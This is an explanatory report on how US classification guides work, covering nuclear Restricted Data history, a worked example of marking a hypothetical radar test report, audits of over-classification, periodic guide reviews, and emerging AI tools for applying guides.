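In uranium enrichment, the government restricted information instead of opening it. SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) uses lasers to separate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. An official could not have classified this information under the executive order, because it was privately generated.

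Enrichment was already a partial exception to secrecy from creation. Under notices that the government published in 1967 and 1972, research on new separation methods could stay unclassified until it showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. The NSA similarly let small quantum devices stay unclassified, but it kept its thresholds secret. Because the enrichment threshold was public, a company could know that success might end its freedom to publish. It couldn't know exactly when, since engineers can easily disagree about whether a laboratory result has reasonable potential.

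The classification of SILEX was the first use of a safeguard for private inventors. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it need not give details. These requirements make such decisions rare and visible. They also fit awkwardly with the Act's theory that such information is secret from birth, which implies that the Secretary only recognised a status the information already had and that the developers had been handling Restricted Data all along. In practice, no company can run its business on that theory, and the written determination gives it a date from which to change its behaviour.

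Earlier officials had relied on requests. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop researching gas centrifuges, another enrichment technology, and they did. Such cooperation avoids a legal fight, but it leaves unclear what the government could have compelled.

### The Progressive case

The government did go to court once, in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had assembled the article from unclassified sources. He had no clearance and no access to Restricted Data, according to *The Conundrums of Atomic Secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history in Physics Today. The case was therefore a nearly pure test of whether the Act can stop an outsider from publishing a secret worked out from public material.

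In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. *The Progressive* later refused to comply, and the government persuaded a federal district court to issue a preliminary injunction against publication. After another publication printed essentially the same information, the government dropped the lawsuit and the injunction ended.

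The case did not settle whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows the government to enforce the Act against someone who never had access to its secrets. One trial judge thought the danger great enough to stop the article temporarily, but a preliminary injunction only holds things in place until a court can decide the dispute, and no court ever did. Neither a future publisher nor the government can count on winning a similar case.

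In May 1978, a visitor without a clearance found a report containing secret weapon design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. A reviewer had declassified it by mistake. A year later, while searching for material relevant to the lawsuit, the same visitor found another. "Public sources" can therefore include documents the government released by mistake, and a court might treat a secret found on a library shelf differently from one that a writer deduced.

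Readers could also infer from the lawsuit that the government thought the article was worth suppressing. Part 1045 now forbids people with access to nuclear secrets from commenting on whether something in the open literature is accurate or classified, since a comment can do more harm than the publication. But the government can hardly ask a judge to stop an article without implying that some of it is accurate.

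### The review of the mid-1990s

In December 1993, after the Cold War had ended, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised a full review of what nuclear secrecy was for. Her department had about 50 headquarters guides and 800 local ones, with thousands of topics. About 50 experts in seven groups began the review in March 1995, and their unclassified report came out in October 1997.

A National Academy of Sciences committee had already advised the department in 1995 to "maintain stringent security around sharply defined and narrowly circumscribed areas" and to reduce or end secrecy elsewhere. It wanted whoever argued for classification to bear the burden of proof. The review group took a similar approach, identifying 137 topics that deserved "higher fences", meaning stricter protection than they had, and recommending that many others be opened. The reasoning is that guards, clearances and attention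 are limited, and people take a Secret stamp less seriously when it also appears on trivial documents. The list of 137 topics is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether the group chose well.

The group also wanted Congress to stop making nuclear data secret from the moment it is created, so that the Secretary would have to designate each kind of Restricted Data. It recommended abolishing the confusing category of Formerly Restricted Data and requiring authors to mark each portion of a nuclear document, which would make it easier to release the portions that aren't secret. The Act's definition of Restricted Data still begins with "all data", so the Secretary doesn't have to designate each kind. Formerly Restricted Data still exists, and agencies may still choose whether to mark portions of documents that contain Restricted Data.

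The department made only the changes that it could make alone. It declassified many topics, though Quist complains that it sometimes did so without the further study the group had asked for. In rules that took effect in 1998, it set out the criteria and presumptions for nuclear secrecy in public regulations for the first time, as the academy's committee had urged. It later revised those rules into their present form (Department of Energy 2018). The rules also let the director classify new information in a field that the department had already opened, unless the information has spread widely in the open literature. Officials had previously believed that they could not put a declassified nuclear fact back under the Act's protection.

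### Whether secrecy should be the default

Supporters of the nuclear default argue that a discovery can be most dangerous before any official has heard of it. In 1940 physicists in America withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor, although no statute required them to. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. A published American figure might have corrected them. Waiting for an official to find the paper and sign a decision would have been too slow.

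Mistaken releases are also hard to reverse. Between 1955 and 1978 the government released much nuclear information to build up a civilian industry, and some of it helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. In 1981 Congress had to create a new category of controlled but unclassified nuclear information, partly to limit the spread of facts that were no longer secret. The stakes are also unusual, and D'Agostino (2021) summarises the idea behind Restricted Data as the belief that a threat as singular as the bomb needs a special legal construction.

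Four of the Manhattan Project's senior reviewers put the opposing view to Groves in August 1946: "The facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information." They thought trying to do so even for a year or two was bad for the country. Outsiders can also detect the secrecy itself. A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret.

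A closed default requires a great deal of reviewing, and reviewers under pressure make mistakes. In early 1973, about 25 people at Los Alamos reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, roughly 470 each per day, and declassified 234,315 of them. Congressional auditors later estimated that 6 percent of the laboratory's declassifications that year were wrong. At that rate, this review alone would have wrongly declassified about 14,000 documents. The misplaced report in the library came from the same program. The closed default was meant to prevent dangerous releases, but it helped cause some because reviewers had to pick out the real secrets from hundreds of thousands of harmless papers.

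It also makes abuse easier, since an official who wants to hide something can simply leave it secret. In 1947 and 1948 the commission's staff kept reports on human radiation experiments classified for reasons that included lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment". The present rule and the executive order both forbid secrecy for such reasons, but a forbidden motive is harder to detect when nobody had to give a reason for the secrecy.

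Secrecy from creation was easiest to defend when Congress adopted it. The government owned almost all the fissionable material in the country, and most nuclear research took place in its own facilities, so the law mostly restated what the government's own people already knew. Such secrecy is much harder to justify once private laboratories do the work, as the centrifuge companies and SILEX's developers discovered, and any similar law on AI would face this problem from the start. The record supports secrecy by default only for a short list of facts that would directly help someone build a weapon or produce the material for one, not for "all data", because the government has spent most of the decades since 1946 declassifying the rest.

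## Applying a guide to a new document

A guide has an effect only when someone uses it to mark a document, and that person usually did not help write the guide and has other work to finish. This applies both to guides that make facts secret, like Lantern's, and to guides that release them, like a nuclear guide.

### Four sentences from a test report

In June 2026 the Lantern engineer drafts this paragraph for a report on tests in the rain:

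> Rain shortens Lantern's range. We ran the test with the receiver gain at setting 4. In dry air the same morning, the radar lost the drone at 8.4 kilometres. It also mistook a drone flying in slow circles for a gull.

She takes the sentences one at a time and looks for a line in the guide that covers each.

| Sentence | Matching line in the guide | Mark | Declassify on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain shortens the range | The fact that rain shortens the distance at which Lantern detects small drones, without figures | (U) | |
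| Gain at setting 4 | Procedures and equipment settings for testing in rain, without results | (CUI) | |
| Lost at 8.4 kilometres | Greatest distance at which Lantern detects a small drone | (S) | 1 March 2036 |
| Slow circles taken for a gull | Flight patterns that the software mistakes for birds | (S) | Corrected software on every set, or 1 March 2028, whichever comes first |

The marks go in front of each "portion" of the document. Under the implementing rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), a portion is ordinarily a paragraph, though titles, subject lines, charts and bullet points count too. Her four sentences are drafted as one paragraph, so they get a single (S), and a colleague who wants to reuse the first sentence has to go back to the guide to learn that it is unclassified. It is better to split the paragraph into four bullets and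 mark each one. If only a small part of a document is classified, the NSA's classification manual (2018) suggests moving that part to a classified addendum where practicable and leaving the rest unclassified.

The whole report takes the highest classification level of any portion, so she puts "Secret" at the top and bottom of the first page and any cover. She copies any dissemination controls, such as the one that lets cleared Australians and Britons see the range. Then she adds three lines.

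- Classified By: her name and position
- Derived From: Lantern Security Classification Guide, Department of the Army, 1 March 2026
- Declassify On: 20360301

The new document has no line giving the reason for classification because, under the rule, the reason doesn't carry over from the guide. Anyone who wants to know why the range is secret has to check the guide.

The report's declassification date is the latest date that applies to anything in it. The sentence about slow circles could become public in 2028, but the report containing it stays classified until 2036, since portion marks show a level and not a date. According to the NSA's manual, most of that agency's original classification decisions last 25 years. If the engineer added one sentence that the NSA had classified that month for 25 years, the whole report would stay classified until 2051.

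If she had also drawn on a classified navy report, she would write "Multiple Sources" on the second line and attach a list of the sources. If that report had no declassification date, she would calculate one by counting 25 years from the day the report was written.

Finally, she reads the whole report as an outsider would. If the title page gives the date and place of the rain test and a later page mentions that the radar lost drones, she applies the marking the guide gives for that combination. This is still derivative classification, because the official has already decided how to classify the combination. If she noticed a revealing combination that no guide covered, she would have to refer it to an official with original classification authority.

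Email makes marking harder because a reply must carry the markings of the entire string beneath it. If a colleague replies "Thanks" to a message that is classified Secret until 2036, the reply must also be marked Secret until 2036.

### How guidance reaches a contractor

The engineer works for a company, so the army has to pass its rules to her through the contract. It does this with DD Form 254, the Department of Defense Contract Security Classification Specification (Department of the Air Force, *DoD Information Security Program*). The form sets out the security requirements and guidance for that contractor, and normally refers to a guide. It can contain the classification instructions itself when no guide is available, but the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) describes that as rare. If the army revises the Lantern guide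 and nobody amends the form, the engineer may go on marking documents by the old edition for years.

She must be trained before she marks anything, and the executive order suspends the marking authority of anyone who misses the refresher required every two years. But when the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, looked at 19 defense organisations for *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), it found that the courses at eight of them (nine, according to the report's summary page) left out basics such as which markings a document needs. Seven years later, most of the derivative classifiers who answered the Inspector General's questions had not been trained in how to challenge a marking they thought was wrong.

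### When the guide gives no clear answer

Suppose the engineer discovers that Lantern picks up drones better over snow, and the guide doesn't mention snow. She can't treat the fact as unclassified just because the guide omits it, so she has to protect it and refer it to an official. Under the NSA's manual, staff also mark the information tentatively with the words "pending classification review" and the title of the right official, and this step would work anywhere. The order's rule that doubtful cases stay unclassified applies to that official's decision, so the engineer can't rely on it to publish the fact herself.

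Conflicts between guides are harder to handle. The navy's guide to its shipboard Lantern marks the range Confidential, while the army's guide marks the range of its own set Secret. If the two sets share an antenna, a report that compares them and gives the navy's figure as Confidential reveals the army's Secret one. It is sensible to protect both figures as Secret for now and write to the contact each guide must name, since only the officials who signed the guides can settle the conflict.

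More than 60 percent of the derivative classifiers whom the DoD Inspector General questioned had seen similar information classified at different levels. Most of them dealt with the conflict by using the higher level. Eighteen percent of them said the guidance was unclear or inconsistent when they tried to resolve it.

Even finding both guides can be difficult. In 2006, 17 defense organisations estimated that they had 2,243 guides between them, while the Defense Technical Information Center, where they were supposed to deposit copies, held about 1,400. Its staff couldn't tell GAO which guides they had and which were missing.

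In January 2008 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence finished a study of classification guidance at eight agencies, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Problems Disclosed on Classification Procedures at Intelligence Agencies*. Its reviewers found "no common understanding of classification levels" among the guides and no consistent account of what counts as damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. They proposed that officials specify whether each item is sensitive because of its content, its source, the method of analysis, or the date or place of collection. This would help users resolve conflicts between guides. A user who knows that one guide protects the camera and another protects the picture, for example, can often see that both are right. The office also wanted a single guide for all the intelligence agencies.

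The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which obtained the study, disagreed with it. FAS's *U.S. Intelligence Agencies Rethink Classification Policy* calls consistency "at most a secondary virtue", because a badly justified secret does less harm if agencies keep it inconsistently. FAS thought it more important to narrow the definition of intelligence sources and methods, which can cover a newspaper subscription. I think FAS is right about the definition but too hopeful about inconsistency. If people who find two classification levels for the same information mostly pick the higher, conflicting guides tend to spread the stricter rule.

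Since a leak doesn't declassify anything, the engineer can't cite a newspaper article as grounds for marking Lantern's range at a lower level. The same holds if a clerk releases the figure without authority. The phrase "beyond five kilometres" is different because the army released it properly. People also make the opposite mistake of classifying too much. The Inspector General's staff found a document whose writer had classified an analysis of a publicly available report on corruption without citing any authority.

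### Bad markings and bad decisions

Audits of classified documents tend to find high error rates, but these rates combine paperwork errors with wrong classification decisions. If the engineer leaves the guide's date off the "Derived From" line, the range is still correctly marked Secret. Marking "Rain shortens Lantern's range" Secret is a wrong decision even if she fills in every line correctly.

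The two defense reviews and a review by ISOO give separate figures for decisions about secrecy. ISOO examined more than 1,000 documents from several agencies for its fiscal year 2008 report, according to FAS's *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program*.

| Review | Documents | Documents with faulty markings or other discrepancies | Doubtful or wrong decisions about secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
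| GAO, 2006 | 111 | 93 (84%) | 29 (26%) questioned |
| ISOO, fiscal year 2008 | More than 1,000 | | More than 25% questioned |
| DoD Inspector General, 2013 | 220 | 70% | 23 (about 10%) misclassified or over-classified |

GAO took its documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense and didn't choose them at random, so its percentages describe those 111 documents and not the Pentagon as a whole. (Its summary page counts 92 with marking errors instead of 93.) GAO sent its doubts about 29 documents back to the offices concerned, and three of the five offices replied, covering 17 of those documents. In 13 of the 17, GAO had asked whether everything marked Confidential or Secret needed to be. The offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth should drop from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three. The offices therefore admitted a wrong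 level in six of the 111 documents, about 5 percent, while the auditors suspected some fault in 26 percent. The true share for this sample probably lies between those figures, though no office answered for the other 12 documents.

The marking errors were more numerous, 213 in all, or nearly two per document. Some were trivial, such as an unmarked subject line, but in 42 percent of the documents the writer did not give proper details of the sources, which a reader needs to check the decision against a guide. A quarter of the documents had improper declassification instructions, including codes that the government had abolished.

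Changing rules explain some marking errors. In 2006 GAO listed a "Classified By" line on a derivative document as an error, but the 2009 order requires one. By 2013 the Inspector General had found faults in the classification block of 52 percent of documents, partly because staff hadn't yet adopted the new line.

Software also caused errors. Every email that the Inspector General's staff reviewed had an error in its marking or classification, and they blamed marking tools that let users accept a default without thinking. One template was automatically marked Secret even though it contained only a statement that there was nothing significant to report. The department planned to require tools with no default, so that writers would have to choose a marking.

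The Reducing Over-Classification Act required the Inspector General to carry out this review and a second one in 2016. By then the Defense Department had fully implemented two of the 13 recommendations and partly implemented the other 11, according to The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016). The Justice Department's Inspector General, in a review under the same Act, found a similar mix of faulty markings and unnecessary classification. Three parts of that department, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, had also recorded many derivative decisions as original ones, so some of the people applying guides evidently didn't know whether they were making a new decision or following an existing one.

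The inspectors in the 2013 review were checking whether officials had followed the classification rules, so their 10 percent is not the share of Pentagon secrets that are needless. They also checked 254 guides and found valid reasons for classification throughout, but by the same test. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* rightly objects that this treats classification as a matter of procedure and leaves aside what gets classified and why. If the Lantern guide made the colour of the radar's trailer Secret, an engineer who marked it Secret would count as accurate. In 2004 a former defense official told Congress that half of all classified information might be over-classified, including items classified at too high a level. That estimate covered the wider problem of unnecessary secrecy, but it was an impression and not a measurement.

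The Information Security Oversight Office's newest findings, for fiscal year 2024, include deficient guides and staff who had never heard of the guides that applied to them. The office's director, Michael Thomas, has since described revised inspection criteria meant to expose systemic weaknesses and reduce over-classification, according to ClearanceJobs.

### Why doubtful cases go up a level

Suppose the engineer is 95 percent sure that her sentence about snow is unclassified. If she marks it unclassified and is wrong, she may lose her clearance and therefore her job, and in a bad case she could be prosecuted. If she marks it Secret and is wrong, some people she will never meet can't read it. She therefore has more reason to mark it Secret, even though she is almost sure it is unclassified.

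Someone who under-marks a report is also more likely to be caught than someone who over-marks one. An under-marked report circulates widely, so it will probably reach someone who recognises the secret eventually. An over-marked report goes to a few cleared readers, who have their own work to do and nothing to gain by complaining. One would therefore expect the "better-safe-than-sorry" habit that the Inspector General found among people facing conflicting guidance.

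Officials reply that the system already corrects for this through training, sanctions and self-inspection. Under the executive order, people who negligently classify information in violation of its rules face the same penalties, from a reprimand to dismissal, as people who negligently disclose a secret. Agencies must withdraw classification authority from anyone who shows a pattern of error. They must also count the handling of classified information as a critical element in the job ratings of people who do much of it. But only disclosure can also be a crime, and an agency can punish over-marking only if somebody notices it.

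Agencies must regularly check representative samples of their own classification decisions, and the officials who carry out these self-inspections must have the power to correct mistakes. In 2006, only eight of the 19 defense organisations that GAO visited carried out self-inspections, and more than half made less rigorous assistance visits instead. By 2013 the Pentagon was collecting about 40 self-inspection reports. The Inspector General's findings largely matched them, so the department knew its weaknesses, but 70 percent of the sampled documents still had discrepancies.

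The best evidence for the official view comes from the Energy Department. According to beSpacific's *GAO Reports Address Government Document Classification*, GAO attributed Energy's "largely successful history" of correct classification to systematic training, comprehensive guidance and rigorous oversight, on the same day in 2006 that it criticised the Pentagon. GAO also worried that a recent reorganisation of Energy's oversight might undermine that success. Energy's classifiers are specialists who may rule only on subjects they know. The Pentagon had more than 1.8 million cleared people who might mark a document, and a short course every two years won't make them specialists.

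### Guides that a computer can read

Avoiding many of the errors in GAO's sample required no judgment. If each line of a guide were a database record with separate fields for the fact, level, date and controls, a program could fill in the source, find the latest date and prevent users from saving a document with an unmarked paragraph.

Deciding which line applies is harder. A search for "kilometres" would find the engineer's third sentence but miss the soldier's statement that Lantern gave 40 seconds' warning of a drone flying at a known speed. In a University of Idaho thesis, Amack developed an automated process and a tool for derivative classification, and named conflicting guides as one obstacle. In 2024 a Pentagon records official, J.D. Smith, announced a "big breakthrough" in a University of Maryland project on declassification, saying that language models could now use context to tell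 a kiloton of grain from a kiloton of nuclear yield. Federal News Network's *DoD study sees ‘big breakthrough’ with using AI for declassification* describes this as a proof of concept and gives no error rate.

The Air Force told GAO in 2006 that it was making electronic versions of its roughly 525 guides. Nearly two decades later, Winston Beauchamp, a former director of security for the service, complained that guides were still usually on paper, so the people writing them couldn't compare them. AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* reports Beauchamp's 2025 talk about Battering Ram, an AI-based tool that scans a paper guide and picks out its elements. The aim was a database showing the conditions under which each item is unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. The tool was still being built, and officials were still working on contracts.

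If the original guide lacks those conditions, scanning it won't add them. Beauchamp's example was a guide under which a document might be either unclassified or Top Secret. A computer can find such a line faster than a person, but an official still has to rewrite it.

Battering Ram is now part of a larger effort, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). On 28 August 2026 the Air Force issued a request for information asking companies what they could offer, with answers due a week later. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* summarises the request, which covers the whole life of a classification decision and any digital guidance. The request describes what the Air Force wants, which it may not yet have.

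Five weeks later Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that his memo calls for an "initial small-scale deployment" within six months, by early April 2027. The memo describes ACME as a suite of tools that the Air Force has already created, which is hard to reconcile with the questions the service had just asked vendors. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. A register of decisions would be a great improvement on the incomplete library that GAO found, but officials would still have to make the decisions themselves, as the executive order requires. By late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described a rollout,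 most likely the start of the small trial that Feinberg had ordered.

In the meantime, ISOO Notice 2026-01, dated 30 March 2026, forbids agency staff to enter classified information or CUI into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not approved for such material. An army analyst who pasted the engineer's paragraph into a public chatbot to ask how to mark it would make the disclosure that the marking is meant to prevent. Pasting in the guide would also be a disclosure if the guide is itself classified or CUI.

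Under the notice, agencies judge particular systems themselves, with advice from their technology and classification staff. The notice distinguishes "open" systems, which adapt to new inputs, from "closed" systems, which stay fixed until somebody changes them. Closed systems are better suited to marking, because two engineers with the same sentence should get the same answer. But the notice calls closed systems largely predictable and counts pre-trained models among them, which goes too far, because a fixed language model can still answer the same question differently on different days, depending on how its operators set it up.

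The notice governs what goes into these systems but not the accuracy of the markings they produce, and the public accounts of ACME and Battering Ram give no accuracy figures. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling but could also misclassify things faster, and that adversaries might piece together secrets from a quicker flow of declassified material. A tool that was 99 percent accurate would make 490,000 errors across the 49 million derivative decisions agencies reported for 2017.

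A fair test of a tool that applies a classification guide would count secrets marked as open separately from open facts marked as secret, because the two errors do different kinds of harm and a single percentage would hide the difference. The responsible officials would have to settle the correct markings beforehand by reviewing each test document afresh. If the testers treated the existing markings as correct, or the developers trained the tool on them, it would score well by copying people who choose the higher level whenever they are in doubt.

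## Reviewing and revising a guide

The Department of Defense manual requires officials to review each of their guides at least once every five years, and sooner if policy or the program changes significantly. The official who signed the Lantern guide on 1 March 2026 must therefore review it by 1 March 2031. An official who finds nothing to change still puts the review date on the cover and sends DTIC a new form. Users can then tell whether a guide has been reviewed recently.

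### What prompts a revision

A guide can need revision long before its five years are up. The program may change, for instance if the army adds a jammer to Lantern and the guide has no row about jamming. Technology outside the program may also change, such as if a university publishes a filter that works like Lantern's. A secret may leak, or an employee may successfully challenge a row.

Senior officials can also change the policy that guides must follow. In October 2022 the under secretary for defense intelligence and security issued a memo on the proper use of NOFORN, the ban on release to foreign nationals. According to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022), the memo set out what officials had to do about their guides, partly to remove unnecessary barriers to sharing with allies. A memo like that could oblige the Lantern official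 to reconsider who may see a figure, even if the radar has not changed.

A reorganisation can also trigger a review. If the signing official's job title changes because the office has moved or merged, whoever now holds the authority must review the guide and sign it. If the guide passes to a different part of the department, the new owner has 120 business days, or nearly six months, to reissue or rescind it. Without these rules, users could be left with a guide that nobody felt responsible for.

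### Edits and decisions

Staff can correct spelling, punctuation, spacing and capital letters without the official's signature, provided the correction doesn't alter how a user would interpret the guide. The official has to sign any change to what is classified, at which level, for how long, or who may receive it. The office then sends the revised guide to DTIC, which removes the old version from its index.

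A small edit can change which facts a guide makes secret. Suppose an editor deletes "small" from "Greatest distance at which Lantern detects a small drone" in the Lantern guide. The row now makes the range against large drones secret as well, so the official has to approve the change. Adding a comma can also change what a row covers. "Test settings and failure rates in rain" probably covers only the settings for rain tests, while "Test settings, and failure rates in rain" covers the settings for every test. An editor who isn't sure whether a correction changes the meaning should ask for the official's signature.

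### After a leak

Suppose that in 2027 a newspaper prints Lantern's range. The leak doesn't declassify the figure, but the official must reconsider its classification immediately. The official first checks that the original level and end date were right, and then has four options.

| Decision | Circumstances that might justify it for Lantern's range |
|---|---|
| Keep it Secret | Rivals can't tell whether the newspaper is right, and official confirmation would settle the matter. |
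| Lower it to Confidential | The army has changed its tactics, so an attacker gains less from the figure. |
| Declassify it | Rivals have confirmed the figure with their own flights, and drone hobbyists quote it freely. |
| Raise it to Top Secret | An enemy has begun designing drones around the figure, so an exact value would now do far more damage. |

The manual describes the last option, declassification, as rare and allows it when the leak has gone so far that further protection would be "unrealistic or inadvisable".

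The best reason for keeping a leaked fact classified is that rivals may still doubt it. That reason is fairly strong when a journalist quotes an unnamed source, but much weaker when the official document itself leaks, as the NSA's guide to quantum computing did, because rivals who have read the real document have little left to doubt. A drawback of continued classification is that cleared engineers can't openly discuss a number that everybody else has seen.

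The official also has to consider how to limit the damage, and can act before finishing the review. The army could change the system, for example by fitting Lantern with a stronger transmitter, so that the leaked figure is wrong and the new one is secret. It could also protect related facts more tightly. A rival who knows the range in dry air could combine it with a leaked test result to estimate the range in rain, so the army might restrict access to the rain results. The official weighs the cost of each countermeasure and its chance of working against the harm that doing nothing could cause.

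### When an official may cancel a guide

The army has retired the radar, but it must still meet one of the manual's conditions before it can cancel the Lantern guide. Either officials have declassified everything the guide lists as classified, or a new guide has taken over the classified information and nobody is reasonably likely to need whatever the new guide left out.

This second ground lets an official cancel a guide without deciding whether every fact in it is still sensitive. Suppose the army replaces Lantern in 2034, and the successor's guide takes over the rows on range and the rain filter but omits the row on rainfall, because nobody expects to write about the old radar's failures again. If the official then cancels the Lantern guide, old reports will keep their Secret markings until 2036, but a reviewer handling a historian's request for one in 2035 will have no current row on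 rainfall to consult.

### The government-wide reviews

President Obama's 2009 order also created the Fundamental Classification Guidance Review, which requires every agency with original classification authority to re-examine all its guidance at least once every five years. Agencies have completed three rounds. ISOO (2022) says the review is meant to keep classification up to date and avoid over-classification and unnecessary withholding. Pentagon reviewers check whether each guide fits current technology and operations, whether disclosure is still likely to cause the expected damage, whether another guide contradicts it, whether it reaches its users, and whether it allows for new threats.

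| Round | Agencies | Guides at the start | Result | Guides at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 25 | 3,103 | 869 cancelled or consolidated | Not reported |
| 2017 | 21 | 2,865 | 221 cancelled, 533 consolidated, 14 new | 2,154 |
| 2022 | 18 | 2,460 | 344 fewer after cancellations and consolidations | 2,116 |

The first row comes from the National Archives' announcement, which the National Coalition for History reproduced, the second from ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, and the third from ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* (2023). The 2017 figures should leave 2,125 guides, 29 fewer than the reported total, perhaps because some agencies counted the merged guides that replaced the old ones.

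Each round eliminates many guides, but the number grows again before the next. Agencies finished the 2017 round with 2,154 guides and began the next with 2,460, so the 2022 cuts left them only 38 below where they had been five years earlier. The Navy's total also grew between rounds. Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Reports “Impressive Strides” in Updating Classification* reports that the Navy had cancelled 237 of its 820 guides by early 2012, which would leave 583. It started the 2017 round with 936 and cut them to 421. Some of this growth may not be real, because the 2012 figures left out special access and compartmented programs and agencies may have counted differently from one round to the next. But some regrowth is natural, because new programs need new guides.

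The reviews did not cause every reduction either. The 2012 announcement listed the integrated guide of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, among the highlights of that round. But the office had begun work on the guide in July 2009, five months before the President signed the order that created the review. The Air Force cut its guides from 484 to 295 in a separate study before the 2022 round.

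A drop in the number of guides can be a bad sign, because staff without a guide have to guess what is classified. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency wrote its first guide and the Justice Department wrote five. In 2022 U.S. European Command found during its review that some of its information systems had no classification guidance.

### Whether cancelling guides releases anything

Most of the cancellations in 2017 probably released little information. The Federation of American Scientists observed that agencies had mostly dropped guides for programs that had ended or technologies that nobody used any more, and called the exercise a "housekeeping measure". It still saw some value in the cancellations, because nobody can cite a cancelled guide to justify a new secret. However, a derivative classifier can still copy a marking from an old document.

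Changes to individual rows would be better evidence of reduced secrecy than a drop in the number of guides, and the Pentagon reported hardly any in 2022. Its components went from 2,139 guides to 1,810, which accounts for 329 of the 344 that disappeared across the government. But they changed how long information stays classified in only four cases, lengthening the period in three of them. They did not add or remove any exemptions from automatic declassification.

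Outsiders can learn little, partly because of the form that the Pentagon filled in. The Pentagon answered yes when asked whether reviewers had considered declassifying information and whether they had considered lowering its level. But the form has no line for how many facts they actually declassified or downgraded, so an agency could submit the same answers whether it released a hundred facts or none. Adding the number declassified and the number downgraded would show whether a review had reduced secrecy.

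Some agencies reported substantive changes in 2017. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence cut its NOFORN decisions from 95 to 15 and declassified the existence of a counterterrorism network platform. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reduce the number of its officials with original classification authority from 147 to 21. Intelligence agencies also expected to drop the Confidential level from their guides, which would make some Confidential facts unclassified and raise others to Secret.

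The federation also pointed out that agencies had reported fewer original classification decisions in 2014 to 2016, after the first review, than in any earlier three-year period, though it acknowledged that the figures might be worthless. The count rose by 49 percent in fiscal year 2017, the year of the second review, so the figures give little support to the idea that reviews limit new secrets.

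A review also does not guarantee that the surviving guides meet the basic rules. In fiscal year 2022, ISOO's inspectors read 66 guides from 15 agencies line by line. About 35 percent broke the rule on listing a classification level for each element, ten lacked the proper official's name or signature, and eight had faulty declassification dates or events. Some of these agencies may not have finished their reviews when the inspectors arrived. But two years later, when every agency should have finished, the inspectors still found faults in nearly every guide they examined.

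The five-year rule makes the next round due in 2027. ISOO sent agencies their instructions for the last round on 9 December 2021 (ISOO 2023), so the same timetable would put the next instructions in December 2026. The office's public page, *Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)*, does not show how far preparations have got. In August 2026 it still listed the summaries from the 2022 round as due "by April 3, 2023" and did not mention a next round.

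### The Pentagon's space secrets

At the end of 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a memo that replaced decades-old rules on the secrecy of military space programs. Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* reports that the memo is classified, so the public knows about it mainly from John Plumb, then the Pentagon's top space policy official, and a department spokesperson. The spokesperson said the new guidance took account of "vast changes in publicly available information on space".

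Plumb was mainly concerned with special access programs, whose extra controls make it hard for parts of the department to talk to each other, even when everyone involved has a Top Secret clearance. Suppose the army puts Lantern's rain filter in such a program. A navy engineer with the same clearance but no access to the program couldn't learn that the filter exists, and might spend a year reinventing it. Plumb thought moving a program from special access to ordinary Top Secret would be of "massive value" to the armed forces and would eventually help the United States share more with allies. He also wanted a higher bar for creating these programs, requiring technical as well as policy reasons for the extra secrecy.

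According to Plumb, the memo set minimum classifications for various things, which would let the military services examine their own programs and decide whether each still needed special access. Almost a year later, on 11 December 2024, the head of U.S. Space Command said that no weapon system had made it through the process, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *over-classification* page reports. Outsiders can't easily tell how many programs have left special access since then, because the memo and many details of the programs are secret.

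Plumb's description suggests that one reason for the slow start may be that a minimum sets how far a service may lower a program's protection, but doesn't oblige the service to go that far. Someone in the service still has to propose the change, agree it with every other organisation that shares the technology, and get an official to sign the new guide. The people involved would take the blame if the change exposed something important, while engineers in other offices would get most of the benefit. A deadline for each program, with an explanation required for any that stayed in special access, would have put more pressure on them to act.

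Even if the policy had fully succeeded, the public would have learned very little, because a program moved from special access to Top Secret is still classified. The policy was meant to help people inside the government and allied countries work together, and the fairest way to judge it is by whether it did.

### Keeping up with a fast-moving field

If an agency reviews a guide only every five years, and a row is equally likely to become obsolete at any time, the row will be out of date for an average of two and a half years before the next review is due, and for nearly five in the worst case. Open research passed the 21-qubit threshold in the NSA's quantum guide about two years before the guide's second review was due in 2021. In a slow field such as artillery, a delay like that may not matter much.

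The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center considered a single AI guide for the whole department but concluded that AI was developing too fast, in too many different projects, for anyone to maintain one without slowing the work down. It recommended common principles instead, with each program adding its AI facts to its own guide.

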